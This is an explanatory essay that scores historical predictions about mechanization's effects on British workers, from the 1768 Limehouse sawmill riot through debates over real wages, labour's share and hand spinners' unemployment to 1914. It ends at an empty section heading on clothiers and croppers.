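# How accurately nineteenth-century observers forecast the effects of mechanization

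## What was predicted about machinery, and how an old prediction can be scored

Mechanization is the replacement of hand tools and muscle by powered or self-acting machines. It began to transform British industry in the later eighteenth century, with cotton spinning in the lead, and by 1900 it had reached most manufacturing and much of farming in Britain and the United States. Throughout this period, workers, economists, journalists, officials and parliamentary committees argued about what the machines would do, and many of them made predictions. Since we know what happened, we should be able to judge who was right, though doing so fairly requires some ground rules.

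### A sawmill at Limehouse

A sawmill makes a good first example, because the machine was simple and the people it threatened spoke up early. Before sawmills, two men sawed a log into planks over a pit. The top-sawyer stood on the log and guided a saw five to seven feet long, while the pitman stood underneath and pulled. In 1767 the timber merchant Charles Dingley built a windmill at Limehouse, on the Thames east of London, to do the same job. *London's First Commercial Sawmill* (Bowett, 2008) reports that it followed a Dutch design, started with twenty saw blades and cost £4,454. *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (Cooney, 1998) reports that a wind-driven mill sawed in four or five working days what took sixty days by hand.

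On 10 May 1768 about 500 people came into Dingley's yard and wrecked the mill. *A case of proto-Luddism* (Rosoman, 2022) reprints the Old Bailey trial that followed. Dingley's clerk recalled there that he had argued with one of the leaders and told him the mill had not injured the sawyers. The man answered that this might be so, but "it would hereafter if it had not". He was predicting that the mill would harm the sawyers, but he did not say how much or when.

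Robert Dossie predicted the opposite in the same year. He wrote for the Society of Arts, which gave prizes for useful inventions and had urged Dingley to build. He argued that a ban on sawmills would be "no way advantageous to any particular set of men", because mills in Holland and elsewhere were already sawing planks for the English market. Dossie thought the sawyers would lose that work anyway, to either English or foreign mills. Cooney (1991) sets out Dossie's case in an earlier article also called *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*.

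### What people disagreed about

Predictions about machinery covered more than who would lose work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) surveys what economists feared from machines. It is the nearest thing to a systematic study of these predictions, though nobody seems to have scored them one by one. Much of the debate it describes was about how long the harm would last. Sir James Steuart, writing in 1767, thought that a machine would normally put men out of work only if it was introduced very suddenly, and that the disruption would then pass while the gain in output remained. Others argued about what would happen to overall wages, whether economic growth could continue, and whether a society of factory owners and poor labourers could remain stable.

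This section uses four terms to distinguish these disputes. The first is displacement, the loss of particular jobs or earnings because a machine does the task. In *Letter LIX* of his series on London labour, published in July 1850, the journalist Henry Mayhew recorded a mill foreman's estimate that a twenty-horsepower steam engine sawed as many deals (softwood planks) in a day as sixty men. It took the foreman and five others to run the engine.

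Compensation is the creation of other demand for labour that offsets displacement, through lower prices, new investment or new products. The same foreman's mill sawed deals for 2s. 6d. a dozen, against 3s. 6d. by hand. Customers could spend the shilling they saved on more building or on something else, and either would create work. Mokyr and colleagues add the jobs that machines created for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new trades such as telegraphy. One of the sawyers Mayhew interviewed knew the price argument and rejected it. Some people might gain from cheaper wood, he said, "but we think society loses more than it gets".

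Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking away work faster than other work appears. John Maynard Keynes described it in 1930 as efficiency growing "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption". A trade can therefore lose many jobs to machines without any technological unemployment in the country as a whole, and a prediction that a trade will lose jobs is much more likely to be right than a prediction of national technological unemployment.

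The real wage is the money wage adjusted for the prices workers paid. A veteran sawyer told Mayhew that he had averaged 35s. a week twenty-six years before, and that the trade now averaged no more than 20s. That is a fall of 43 percent in money. Another sawyer mentioned that food had been cheap for some time, so the fall in what a sawyer's family could buy was presumably smaller. (For British workers in general, historians still dispute when real wages rose.)

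### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to find out how well people have predicted events ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from the forecasts he used, most of which date from the 1960s to the 1980s. He also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its results had some of the same problems.

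He puts imprecision first among the obstacles. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if the right data are missing. A 1967 forecast gave a figure for Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources the checkers found counted only those 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done fine if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly if they gave each one 90 percent.

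Two more of his complaints concern difficulty and motive. Anybody can build up a good record by predicting things that were going to happen anyway, so a score means little without a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster has to beat. And few people who made long-range forecasts expected anyone to come back and check. (Philip Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters avoid most of these problems, but mainly over horizons of five years or less.)

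These five obstacles all apply to the machinery debate, and most are more serious there. Britain took its first census in 1801, so nobody can count the sawyers of 1768. In 1782 the Society of Arts announced that sawmills were "now firmly established in England", but it gave no numbers or places, and Cooney found little other evidence that they were. Incentives were arguably worse than weak, because petitioners who wanted protection from machines and mill owners who wanted to be left alone both had reason to exaggerate. These problems rule out a meaningful hit rate for the century as a whole. They matter less when judging a single claim, as long as the judgement is broken into parts.

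The economic historian Stanley Engerman gives some guidance on which parts. Engerman (2005), in *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts*, distinguishes five ways for a forecast to go wrong:

- The forecaster uses a wrong or incomplete model and misses side effects.
- A shock arrives that the forecaster did not allow for.
- The underlying figures are wrong.
- The forecast belongs to a policy debate, and ideology or the wish to persuade has shaped it.
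- The forecaster describes an end state and gives no thought to how long it will take to get there.

Engerman thinks the timing of predicted changes gets less attention than it deserves, and his best example is from the campaign against slavery. In the 1790s some people argued that Parliament did not need to abolish slavery in the colonies because it would quickly die out once the Atlantic slave trade stopped. William Wilberforce and William Pitt calculated that this would take between 220 and 250 years in Jamaica if nobody did anything further. Both forecasts had the same end state, but the difference in timing completely changed their practical meaning.

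### A scoring scheme

The following steps are an attempt to deal with these problems, or at least to make them visible.

1. Quote the claim in its own words and give its date. Paraphrase tends to make vague claims look sharper than they were.

2. Decide what kind of statement it is. A forecast is about what will happen. A warning is about what will happen unless somebody acts, and a conditional statement is about what follows if something else comes first. Advocacy asks for a policy and uses a prediction as support. Real texts mix them. In an 1816 newspaper letter on the Luddite Bicentenary (2016) blog, the writer argues that if manufacturers go on extending machinery "to the exclusion of manual labour", the population must starve, which is conditional. He then urges employers to hire the poor in place of machines and promises that poor-rates (the local tax for poor relief) will fall immediately,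 which is advocacy with a quite testable forecast inside it.

3. Fix a resolution date, the date at which to judge the claim. If the text gives one, use it. If not, the rule is thirty years after the claim, roughly a working life, or 1914 for claims about the long run. No date falls later than 1914. For a conditional statement the clock starts when the condition comes true, and if it never does, the claim is not scorable. Thirty years is arbitrary, so where another date would change the grade, the scorer should mention it.

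4. Choose the outcome measure that best fits the words. For a claim about a trade this means employment and earnings in that trade, and for a claim about the working class as a whole it means something like the average real wage.

5. Grade direction, size, timing and mechanism separately, each as right, partly right, wrong or not scorable. William Stanley Jevons shows why. In 1865 he predicted that the limits of British coal would check the country's progress within a century. Engerman considers him close on the timing of Britain's relative decline and wrong about the reason, and a single mark would hide that.

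6. Compare the claim with a baseline forecast for the same measure over the same years.

### Thomas Mortimer's thousands

In 1772 the English writer Thomas Mortimer published *The Elements of Commerce, Politics, and Finance*. Its full title, given on The Online Books Page's *More about Thomas Mortimer*, describes it as a supplement to the education of British youth, so it was hardly a forecast. Mokyr and colleagues quote his wish never to see machines such as saw mills, since these would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race" who already had useful work.

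The wish is advocacy, but the rest is a conditional prediction that thousands will lose their work if sawmills come. Mortimer gave no date, so the prediction should be measured from when sawmills arrived, about fifty years later. Dingley's mill was repaired after the riot at a cost of £1,231, but by 1795 it had stood idle for many years, and Cooney finds sawmills virtually absent from Britain until the 1820s. Thirty years after that is the 1850s, so Mayhew's inquiry of 1850 is close to the right moment.

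Mayhew's figures for London seem to support Mortimer's prediction. The number of steam sawmills rose from 15 in 1841 to 68 in 1850. The 1841 census counted 2,978 sawyers in London, and Mayhew, using what the trade told him, put the number at 1,595 in 1850. The manager of one steam mill calculated that steam had replaced 1,500 men. Only a third of the remaining general sawyers could get full employment.

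The national figures are harder to interpret. England and Wales had 24,868 sawyers in 1841, according to Mayhew's census figures, and 24,712 in 1881, according to PastPlace's *1881 Census of England and Wales*. The number barely changed over those forty years, while the population grew by more than half. The 1881 figure may include men who minded saws in steam mills, in which case hand sawing shrank by more than the totals show.

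Mortimer was right about the direction of change, judging mainly by the London evidence. His prediction of size cannot be scored, because "thousands" would fit two thousand men or fifty thousand, and he did not specify a country or separate the sawmills from the other machines he disliked. Timing cannot be scored either. He was partly right about the mechanism. Machines did take the sawyers' work by doing it more cheaply, but "exclude" could mean that a man lost his trade or that he lost all employment, and sawyers who lost their trade did not always lose all employment. Some moved into cutting barrel staves, which the mills could not do well. Others piled timber in the saw-yards for 3s. or 4s. a day, emigrated, or ended up on parish relief. Mortimer did not predict how many would end up in each group.

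How well the prediction does against a baseline depends on the place. A forecast in 1841 that the number of sawyers in England and Wales would stay the same would have been off by less than 1 percent in 1881. In London the same forecast would have failed within nine years, and a forecast that the trend would continue would have done even worse, because the London trade had grown through the 1830s.

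### Famous predictions and warnings that worked

The scheme does not correct for a biased sample of predictions. Engerman points out that wrong forecasts attract attention while accurate ones rarely draw comment, and that with enough forecasters somebody is bound to be right. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in forecasting list a few prescient examples, while those who doubt it list a few disasters. Newspapers reported on the men who broke machines and foretold ruin, but less dramatic predictions could easily go unrecorded. When the first steam sawmill opened at Battersea in about 1806, to cut veneers, other sawyers expected it to take that work but "never expected" steam to cut ordinary timber and deals. We know that they badly underestimated the machine only because Mayhew asked them more than forty years later. Petitions and the evidence given to official inquiries are somewhat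 better sources than famous quotations because they preserve dull predictions as well as striking ones.

Warnings raise a different difficulty, because a warning can prevent what it foretells. Engerman notes that long horizons leave time for policy to push events off course. Take the sawyer at Limehouse and his "hereafter". Thirty years on, in 1798, the mill was derelict and hand sawing carried on much as before, so he looks wrong. But his side had smashed the mill, and that may be part of why so few others went up. Dossie himself blamed the shortage of sawmills on fear of violence and on a widespread belief that Parliament had banned them to protect the sawyers. (Cooney searched for such an act and found none.)

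It is uncertain how much the sawyers' hostility mattered. In his first article, Cooney plays it down because angry textile workers did little to stop spinning machines, and he blames the scarcity of British timber instead. In his second, he concedes that imported timber weakens this explanation, and suggests that if profits were going to be modest anyway, the prospect of lasting resentment could have been enough to put investors off.

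If there is decent evidence that people acted on a warning and that their action affected the outcome, the prediction's direction, size and timing should be graded "not scorable". Without that evidence, the ordinary grades should stand, because otherwise anyone whose prediction failed could claim that people had acted on it. The mechanism can still be graded by looking at a time or place where nobody intervened. The Limehouse sawyer's reasoning holds up when tested this way against London in the 1840s, when the sawyers had given up breaking mills.

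## What happened to wages, jobs and living standards between 1770 and 1914

Many people made predictions about the working class as a whole. Judging these takes national figures for pay, output, health and employment, whereas a count of sawyers is enough to judge a prediction about sawyers. Economic historians have reconstructed most of these national figures for Britain, but they disagree most about the decades before 1840, when much of the argument over machinery took place. How accurate a prediction appears can therefore depend on whose figures one uses.

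### Output rose before wages did

The usual starting point is to compare the average real wage with output per worker, which is real GDP divided by the number of people at work. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, in an index by the economic historian Charles Feinstein, grew by 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

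Engels' pause is Robert Allen's name for the decades before about 1840, when output per worker rose much faster than real wages. In a book published in 1845, just as the pause was ending, Friedrich Engels had described industrialists growing rich on their workers' misery. From 1760 to 1800 real wages grew slightly faster than output per worker, at 0.39 percent a year compared with 0.26. From 1800 to 1830, the core of the pause, output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow at all. Real wages then rose by 0.86 percent a year until 1860, still more slowly than output per worker, and by 1.61 percent a year from 1860 to 1900, faster than output per worker.

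*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects the headline figures of 46 percent growth in output per worker and 12 percent growth in real wages. Allen's method should have given 39 percent for output per worker, and newer GDP estimates give 38. The 12 percent for wages is Feinstein's figure, whereas Allen's own price index gives 18. The corrected gap, 38 percent against 18, is much smaller but still substantial.

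Under the thirty-year rule, each prediction is scored against the change in wages over the three decades after it was made. Crafts gives Allen's wage series at ten-year intervals. On this series, average real wages rose by only 2 to 5 percent in the thirty years after 1780, 1790 and 1800, by 16 percent after 1810, and by about a third after 1820 and 1830. "No change" was therefore an excellent forecast of the average real wage for anyone writing before 1800, and pessimists of the 1790s needed no special insight to be right about it. The same forecast was poor for anyone writing after 1820, even though pessimists of the 1820s had a generation of nearly flat wages as evidence.

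### Prices, pay and working days

Crafts quotes two wage series by other historians, which show real earnings in England rising by 35 percent and 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. The difference matters because a prediction that wages would not rise over those years is nearly right if they rose by 12 percent but plainly wrong if they rose by 46.5 percent.

Part of the disagreement over real wages comes from prices. To turn money wages into real wages, a historian has to decide what workers bought and what they paid for it. Gregory Clark, who produced the 46.5 percent figure, built a new price index to do this. Allen compared it with Feinstein's in *Pessimism preserved* (2007). He thought some of Clark's changes were improvements but that many made the index worse, and when he combined the best parts of both, the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He also notes that wage growth pauses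 even on Clark's index, though less markedly.

The choice of basket matters more in this period than in earlier ones. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructed the budget of a labouring family of five at eight dates over six centuries, using 33 kinds of spending. She then linked the budgets in a chain, so that the weight of each good in the index changes as families change what they buy. Her index, Clark's and the cost of a fixed basket that Allen devised differ surprisingly little until the later eighteenth century. Before then most of what families bought came from English farms, and farm prices tended to move together, so families gained little by switching goods. Afterwards they could turn to sugar, tea, cotton prints and other new products. A fixed basket ignores such switching and overstates price rises in inflationary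 times, which makes real wages look worse than they were. This is some reason to doubt the most pessimistic estimates. (It is not a direct test of Feinstein's index, which is a different thing from Allen's fixed basket.)

The samples of workers differ too. Feinstein averaged the earnings of manual workers across many occupations. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used the wages of building workers, for whom the records are unusually long, and found no trend in real wages before 1800. Few machines competed with builders, so their wages are an odd choice for studying the effects of machinery.

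The 35 percent figure comes from Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), *Unreal wages?*, which addresses a weakness in nearly all long-run wage series. Most surviving records give a daily wage, and historians have usually multiplied it by 250 to get a yearly income, without knowing how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, mostly in the midlands and south. Many of these men also got board and lodging, so they added the cost of a standard basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent. They assume that workers could move between daily and yearly jobs, which would push the income from both towards the same level. Dividing yearly pay by daily pay then gives the number of days a day labourer must have worked. The result is fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

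If these figures are right, conventional series understate workers' incomes in the early industrial period, perhaps by around 30 percent. But part of the extra income was payment for extra work. The forecast that machinery would make labourers work harder for a modest gain therefore looks fairly accurate, at least in direction, while the forecast that it would make them poorer looks wrong.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data or Humphries and Weisdorf's to Feinstein's, though he does not argue the point at length. The assumption that men could move freely between daily and yearly work is strong. But nobody has settled the matter, and the defensible range for real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 is 12 to 47 percent.

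### Allen's explanation and its rivals

Allen thinks the pause came from a shortage of capital. New techniques let a worker produce more, but only if somebody paid for the factory and machine, and for housing and streets in the factory town. In his model, better technology therefore acts like a sudden increase in the number of workers, all of whom need equipping. Employers could not easily make do with less capital per worker. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one input can replace another, at about 0.2, well below the value of 1 that textbooks commonly assume. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, the profit rate rose and profits took a larger share of income.

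The higher profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. As capitalists' share of income grew, investment rose from about 6 percent of GDP in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital, and wages then grew along with productivity.

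Allen used the model to simulate what would have happened under different conditions. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because the population grew about as fast after 1860 as before, and real wages still rose.

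Some historians attribute the pattern to bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices at the start of the century, the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain) kept them high until 1846, and cheap American grain lowered them after 1870. Allen regards these events as incidental because his model reproduces the pattern without them. That seems hasty, since a model can fit without bad harvests even if they had an effect, and wheat prices mattered to families who spent much of their income on bread.

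He has better grounds for rejecting an explanation that borrows from the development economist Arthur Lewis. Lewis argued that wages in a young industrial sector stay low as long as it can draw on underemployed people from the countryside. But agriculture employed only 36 percent of British workers in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 percent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already high by international standards.

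### Was the real puzzle slow productivity?

Crafts accepts that purchasing power grew slowly but thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from this. In his figures, which use the newer GDP estimates, output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 12 percent, so there was little for anyone to gain. Output per worker grew by an average of a little under 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, and growth reached 0.9 percent only after that.

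Productivity grew slowly partly because machinery had barely touched most work outside textiles, metals and machine-making, which together employed just 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851. Steam engines added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) use a different method, which separates productivity from the effect of population on wages, and estimate similarly modest productivity growth of 6 percent per decade between 1770 and 1860.

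Meanwhile the population was growing faster than ever. Crafts reports estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support population growth of just under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling, but the actual rate from 1770 to 1820 was 1.13 percent. He calculates that in earlier centuries the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but this time wages rose a little.

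That makes the forecasts harder to grade, because one could be roughly right about the direction of wages but wrong about the mechanism. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machinery would hold wages down could point in 1830 to wages that had hardly changed. But machines had reached only a small part of the economy by then, and average wages might well have fallen without the growth that came with them.

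### Who got the gains?

Living standards depend on what wages will buy, but judging whether capitalists gained at workers' expense requires comparing wages with the price of what the workers make. Between 1770 and 1840 wages rose by 27 percent relative to the cost of living but by 40 percent relative to the prices of British output in general. Both calculations use the same money wages, and Crafts calls the second measure the real product wage. The results differ largely because cotton cloth and other manufactured exports became much cheaper, which lowered output prices relative to the cost of living.

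Labour's share of national income rises when the real product wage grows faster than output per worker. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8 percent in 1800. Between 1800 and 1840, the real product wage rose 34 percent and output per worker rose 26 percent, which gives a share of about 59 percent in 1840 (55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26). Allen's figure for 1840 is 49 percent. He did not have the newer price data and had to use the cost of living instead.

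Crafts finds that profits rose from 17.2 percent of GDP in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. Labour's share hardly changed, at 61.0 percent in 1770 and 60.2 in 1860, so capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landowners. The timing is odd, because profits stood at 25.9 percent in 1800 and 24.2 percent in 1850, which means all the increase happened before 1800 or in the 1850s. Crafts calculates profits as whatever remains after wages and rents, so errors in either affect the profit figure and probably explain part of the seven-point jump in the 1850s.

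Other estimates mostly support Crafts on labour's share. Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, goes further, finding that real wages grew faster than output per person and that unskilled workers gained most. Allen objects that Clark's GDP figures rest on rents for newly let property. In the inflation around 1800, new rents rose faster than average rents, which would make early GDP look too large and later growth too small. But Allen's later work, based on contemporary tables of the number of families in each class, puts labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

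Using money values throughout, Allen found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. This is his one piece of evidence that does not depend on the choice of price index, and it deserves some weight, but Crafts seems to have the better case. That case also weakens Allen's capital-shortage model, which Allen fitted to a fall in labour's share from 68 percent in 1770 to 58 percent in 1860. If the share barely fell, the model explains a transfer from workers to capitalists that mostly did not happen.

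### Is the delay a myth?

In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, disputed the idea that workers waited decades to benefit. Its article *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* calls that history "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The article is openly polemical. It also attributes the term "Engels's pause", which Allen coined, to Engels and treats this as a reason for suspicion. Its factual claims are still worth testing.

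ITIF's main claim is that the average British worker's wages did not take fifty years to rise. In Allen's series, they rose by 12 percent in the fifty years after 1770, or about 0.2 percent a year, which few workers could have noticed from one year to the next. Clark's figures, or Humphries and Weisdorf's, support the claim better. ITIF instead relies on an article in the *Economic History Review* that found large gains after 1820, which are compatible with a fifty-year wait from 1770.

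ITIF also cites research showing that labour's share changed little between 1820 and 1870. Crafts's estimates are consistent with this, at 59.0 percent in 1820 and 60.2 percent in 1860. But if output grows slowly and labour's share of it is steady, pay grows slowly too. ITIF says that productivity growth was below 0.4 percent a year before 1830 and that there was not enough new output for workers or owners to capture. This is a good argument against the claim that capitalists took the workers' gains, but it explains the delay in living standards rather than refuting it. ITIF is right that historians contest the size of the delay. To show that the claim of a delay is "simply wrong", however, it would have to reject Feinstein's and Allen's wage series, and it gives no reason to do so.

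### Hours and health

People also made many predictions about working life that wages don't measure. If labourers went from working 250 days a year to over 300, some of the growth in output per worker came from longer work, as Allen acknowledges, and pay per day did worse than pay per year. Humphries and Weisdorf quote one estimate as high as 330 days. Hours fell later, when engineers won a 54-hour week in the early 1870s and an Act of 1874 limited textile factories to 56½ hours. The normal week in most trades then changed little until the First World War.

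The industrial towns were extremely unhealthy. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, calculated that a baby born around 1841 could expect to live 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. The figure for England and Wales was about 41. Industrialization moved people from places like Surrey to places like Liverpool, so a family could earn more and still be worse off. Allen links the towns' poor health to the shortage of capital, since builders put up new housing as cheaply as they could. National life expectancy was still about 43 in the 1870s, but it reached about 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century. A prediction in 1840 that industrial towns would go on shortening lives would have been roughly right for a generation.

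### Jobs and unemployment

The number of people with an occupation in Britain more than tripled over the nineteenth century, from about 4.8 million in 1801 to 16.7 million in 1901, according to Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's standard estimates from the census. Agriculture's share of them fell from 36 percent to about 9 percent, but because the total grew so much, the number of people working on the land fell only slightly, from roughly 1.7 million to 1.5 million.

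Some of the new jobs were better. Crafts reports that the lower middle class, which included shopkeepers and clerks, grew from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. The working class stayed at about 61 percent. Particular trades suffered severe losses that are not visible in these totals, and the handloom weavers are the best-known case. The totals also don't show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones.

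No national unemployment series exists for the early decades of mechanization. The census recorded people's occupations but not whether they had work that week, and counts of paupers changed with the rules for poor relief as well as with the state of trade. Anyone scoring an 1820 prediction that technological unemployment would rise across the country therefore has to rely on total employment, local inquiries and what happened to individual trades.

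Better evidence starts around 1870, because many trade unions paid benefits to members without work and so kept count of them. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, later combined their returns. About 1 percent of these unionists were out of work in 1872, over 11 percent in 1879, 10 percent in 1886, 2 percent in 1899, nearly 8 percent in 1908 and 2 percent in 1913. The rate averaged about 4.5 percent over the whole period. It rose and fell sharply with the trade cycle, partly because so many of the members were engineers and shipbuilders, whose work depended on it. It had no clear upward trend, even though mechanization was spreading into new trades such as bootmaking. This is fairly strong evidence against steadily growing technological unemployment among skilled men, but weak evidence about dockers, casual labourers and most working women, whom the returns largely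 left out.

The table below gives the main outcomes for Britain. The figures for 1870 assume steady growth between 1860 and 1900. After 1840, the lower output figures and the higher wage figures combine Crafts's series up to 1860 with Allen's growth rates after that. The range for wages after 1840 is narrow mainly because both versions use Feinstein's earnings data, so it understates the uncertainty.

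| Outcome | 1840 | 1870 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 38–46% above 1780 | 26–40% above 1840 | 72–90% above 1840 |
| Average real wage | 12–47% above 1780 | 38–43% above 1840 | 123–131% above 1840 |
| Labour's share of GDP | 49–65% | 44–65% (estimates for 1860) | about 60% |
| Share of workers in agriculture | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Life expectancy at birth (England and Wales) | about 41 | about 43 | about 48 |
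| Trade unionists out of work | no series | 3.8% (average, 1870–79) | 4.8% (average, 1900–09) |

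## Workers' petitions and Parliament's inquiries, 1779–1841

Hand spinners, cloth finishers and handloom weavers all petitioned Parliament about machinery between 1779 and 1841. Petitioners nearly always wrote about their own trade, so national averages are little help in judging most of their petitions. Employers or a parliamentary committee usually answered them, so both sides left forecasts about the same machines.

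### Hand spinners and the patent machines

A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed in the 1760s, had eight spindles at first and eighty by 1784. It fitted in a cottage and was simple enough for children to use, but its yarn was too soft to work well as warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, patented in 1769, drew the cotton out between rollers and made a thread hard enough for warp. It had to be housed in a mill, driven by water or horses, and licensed from Arkwright.

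In 1779 a crowd in north-west Lancashire destroyed the machinery at Birkacre, a mill near Chorley that belonged to Arkwright and his partners. *The early English cotton industry* (Daniels, 1920) reports that in April 1780 cotton spinners in and around Lancashire petitioned the House of Commons. They blamed their distress partly on war with the American colonies and Spain, which had closed export markets, and partly on the patent machines. They claimed that the war and the machines together threatened them with the total loss of their employment. They added that machine-made goods were worse, which would shrink the trade further.

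The spinners objected to some machines, but by 1780 they had accepted jennies of twenty-four spindles. They told the committee that these were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines were generally in the hands of the rich. Their witnesses said that a woman with a single spindle had earned 10d. to 15d. a day sixteen years before and now earned 3d. to 5d. Weekly earnings on a jenny of twenty-four spindles had fallen from 8s. or 9s. to between 4s. and 6s.

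The manufacturers replied that the cotton trade had doubled in ten years, that the number of looms had trebled, that weavers' wages had risen, and that there was work for still more looms. They said that cheap machine-made warps had created a new calico manufacture, and they expected a great expansion as cotton warps came into use in other kinds of cloth. They also claimed that a jenny spinner could earn 2s. to 2s. 6d. a day. Over a six-day week, that is more than double the earnings the petitioners' witnesses reported. A separate counter-petition warned that foreigners would use the machines if Britain gave them up. The committee included the main points of the manufacturers' evidence in its resolutions, and the Commons agreed to them without opposition.

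Daniels thinks the war caused most of the distress and machines only a small part. This is plausible for the riots, since food was expensive and trade was bad when crowds attacked machines in both 1767 and 1779. But the manufacturers themselves admitted that a woman with one spindle now earned only 3d. or 4d. a day. A slump does not easily explain such low earnings if, as they also claimed, the trade had doubled.

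Some weavers opposed jennies because they feared that employers would demand finer cloth at the old prices. In *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry*, Ogden (1783) credits the magistrate Dorning Rasbotham with persuading them otherwise. Rasbotham argued in a printed address that jennies were in the weavers' true interest. He reminded them that people had raised the same outcry against the flying shuttle, a 1733 device that let a weaver throw the shuttle with one hand, and that weavers now used it to their benefit.

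Ogden himself forecast that Arkwright's machines would raise demand for the jennies' yarn, because more warp would need more weft (the crosswise threads), and "no contrivance in the other machines" could spin weft. His forecast was out of date when he published it, because Samuel Crompton had already built the mule, which combined features of the jenny and the water-frame and largely replaced the jenny. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours by hand in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 on the first mules around 1780, and 300 by about 1795.

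### Where the spinners went

The manufacturers' optimism seemed justified for cotton spinners in Lancashire. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, argued that attacks on spinning machines ended after 1779 because growing trade soon absorbed any spinners the machines displaced.

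Most hand spinners worked in wool or flax, and many lived far from Lancashire. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. Nearly all were women, with some children. In 1820 the cotton industry had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers and 126,000 factory workers. Even if former spinners had taken all of these jobs, only about half of the 700,000 would have been employed.

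Without unemployment statistics, Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. Three of them cover many places. The farming writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found women's work widely available, with spinning in more than half the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden's survey of the poor found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work. In the early 1830s the Poor Law Commissioners, who were reviewing parish relief, sent parishes a questionnaire. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent (some of them the same parishes) reported seasonal work, and 14 percent reported none.

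These surveys covered different places and used different questions, so Schneider also matched the places that appear in both Young and the 1830s replies. In Young's time, only one of them had little or irregular work, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. This comparison is much better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the machines, because farming had been depressed since the end of the Napoleonic Wars and a growing rural population was competing for the same jobs. Still, some parishes blamed the lack of work on the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

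Schneider calls this the largest case of technological unemployment anyone has examined. His evidence for lasting underemployment in the countryside is strong, but his evidence for how many women were out of work at any one time is weaker. The 700,000 spinners did not all work full time. Women fitted spinning around other jobs and relied on it when farms had no work for them. A woman who lost it could therefore have work in August but none in January, which an ordinary count of the unemployed would probably miss.

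The loss of work also took time to reach most spinners, coming later in wool and flax than in cotton. *The Industrial Revolution*, an early twentieth-century economic history, gathers local reports from the 1790s that would have reassured most readers. At Barnstaple in Devon, jennies had made spinners uneasy but had no noticeable effect on trade. At Kendal, complaints had died down. In Gloucestershire, however, machines were pushing out the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to do more work for the same money. According to Schneider (2023), in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, the damage began in the 1780s and lasted until at least the mid-1830s.

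An anonymous booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, but Parliament did not adopt the proposal. In a British Academy article, Humphries and Schneider suggest that historians overlooked hand spinners partly because they were women and children working at home with simple equipment. Legislators may have overlooked them for similar reasons, since women scattered across farming villages were much less likely to alarm a magistrate than a crowd marching on a mill.

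### Clothiers and croppers

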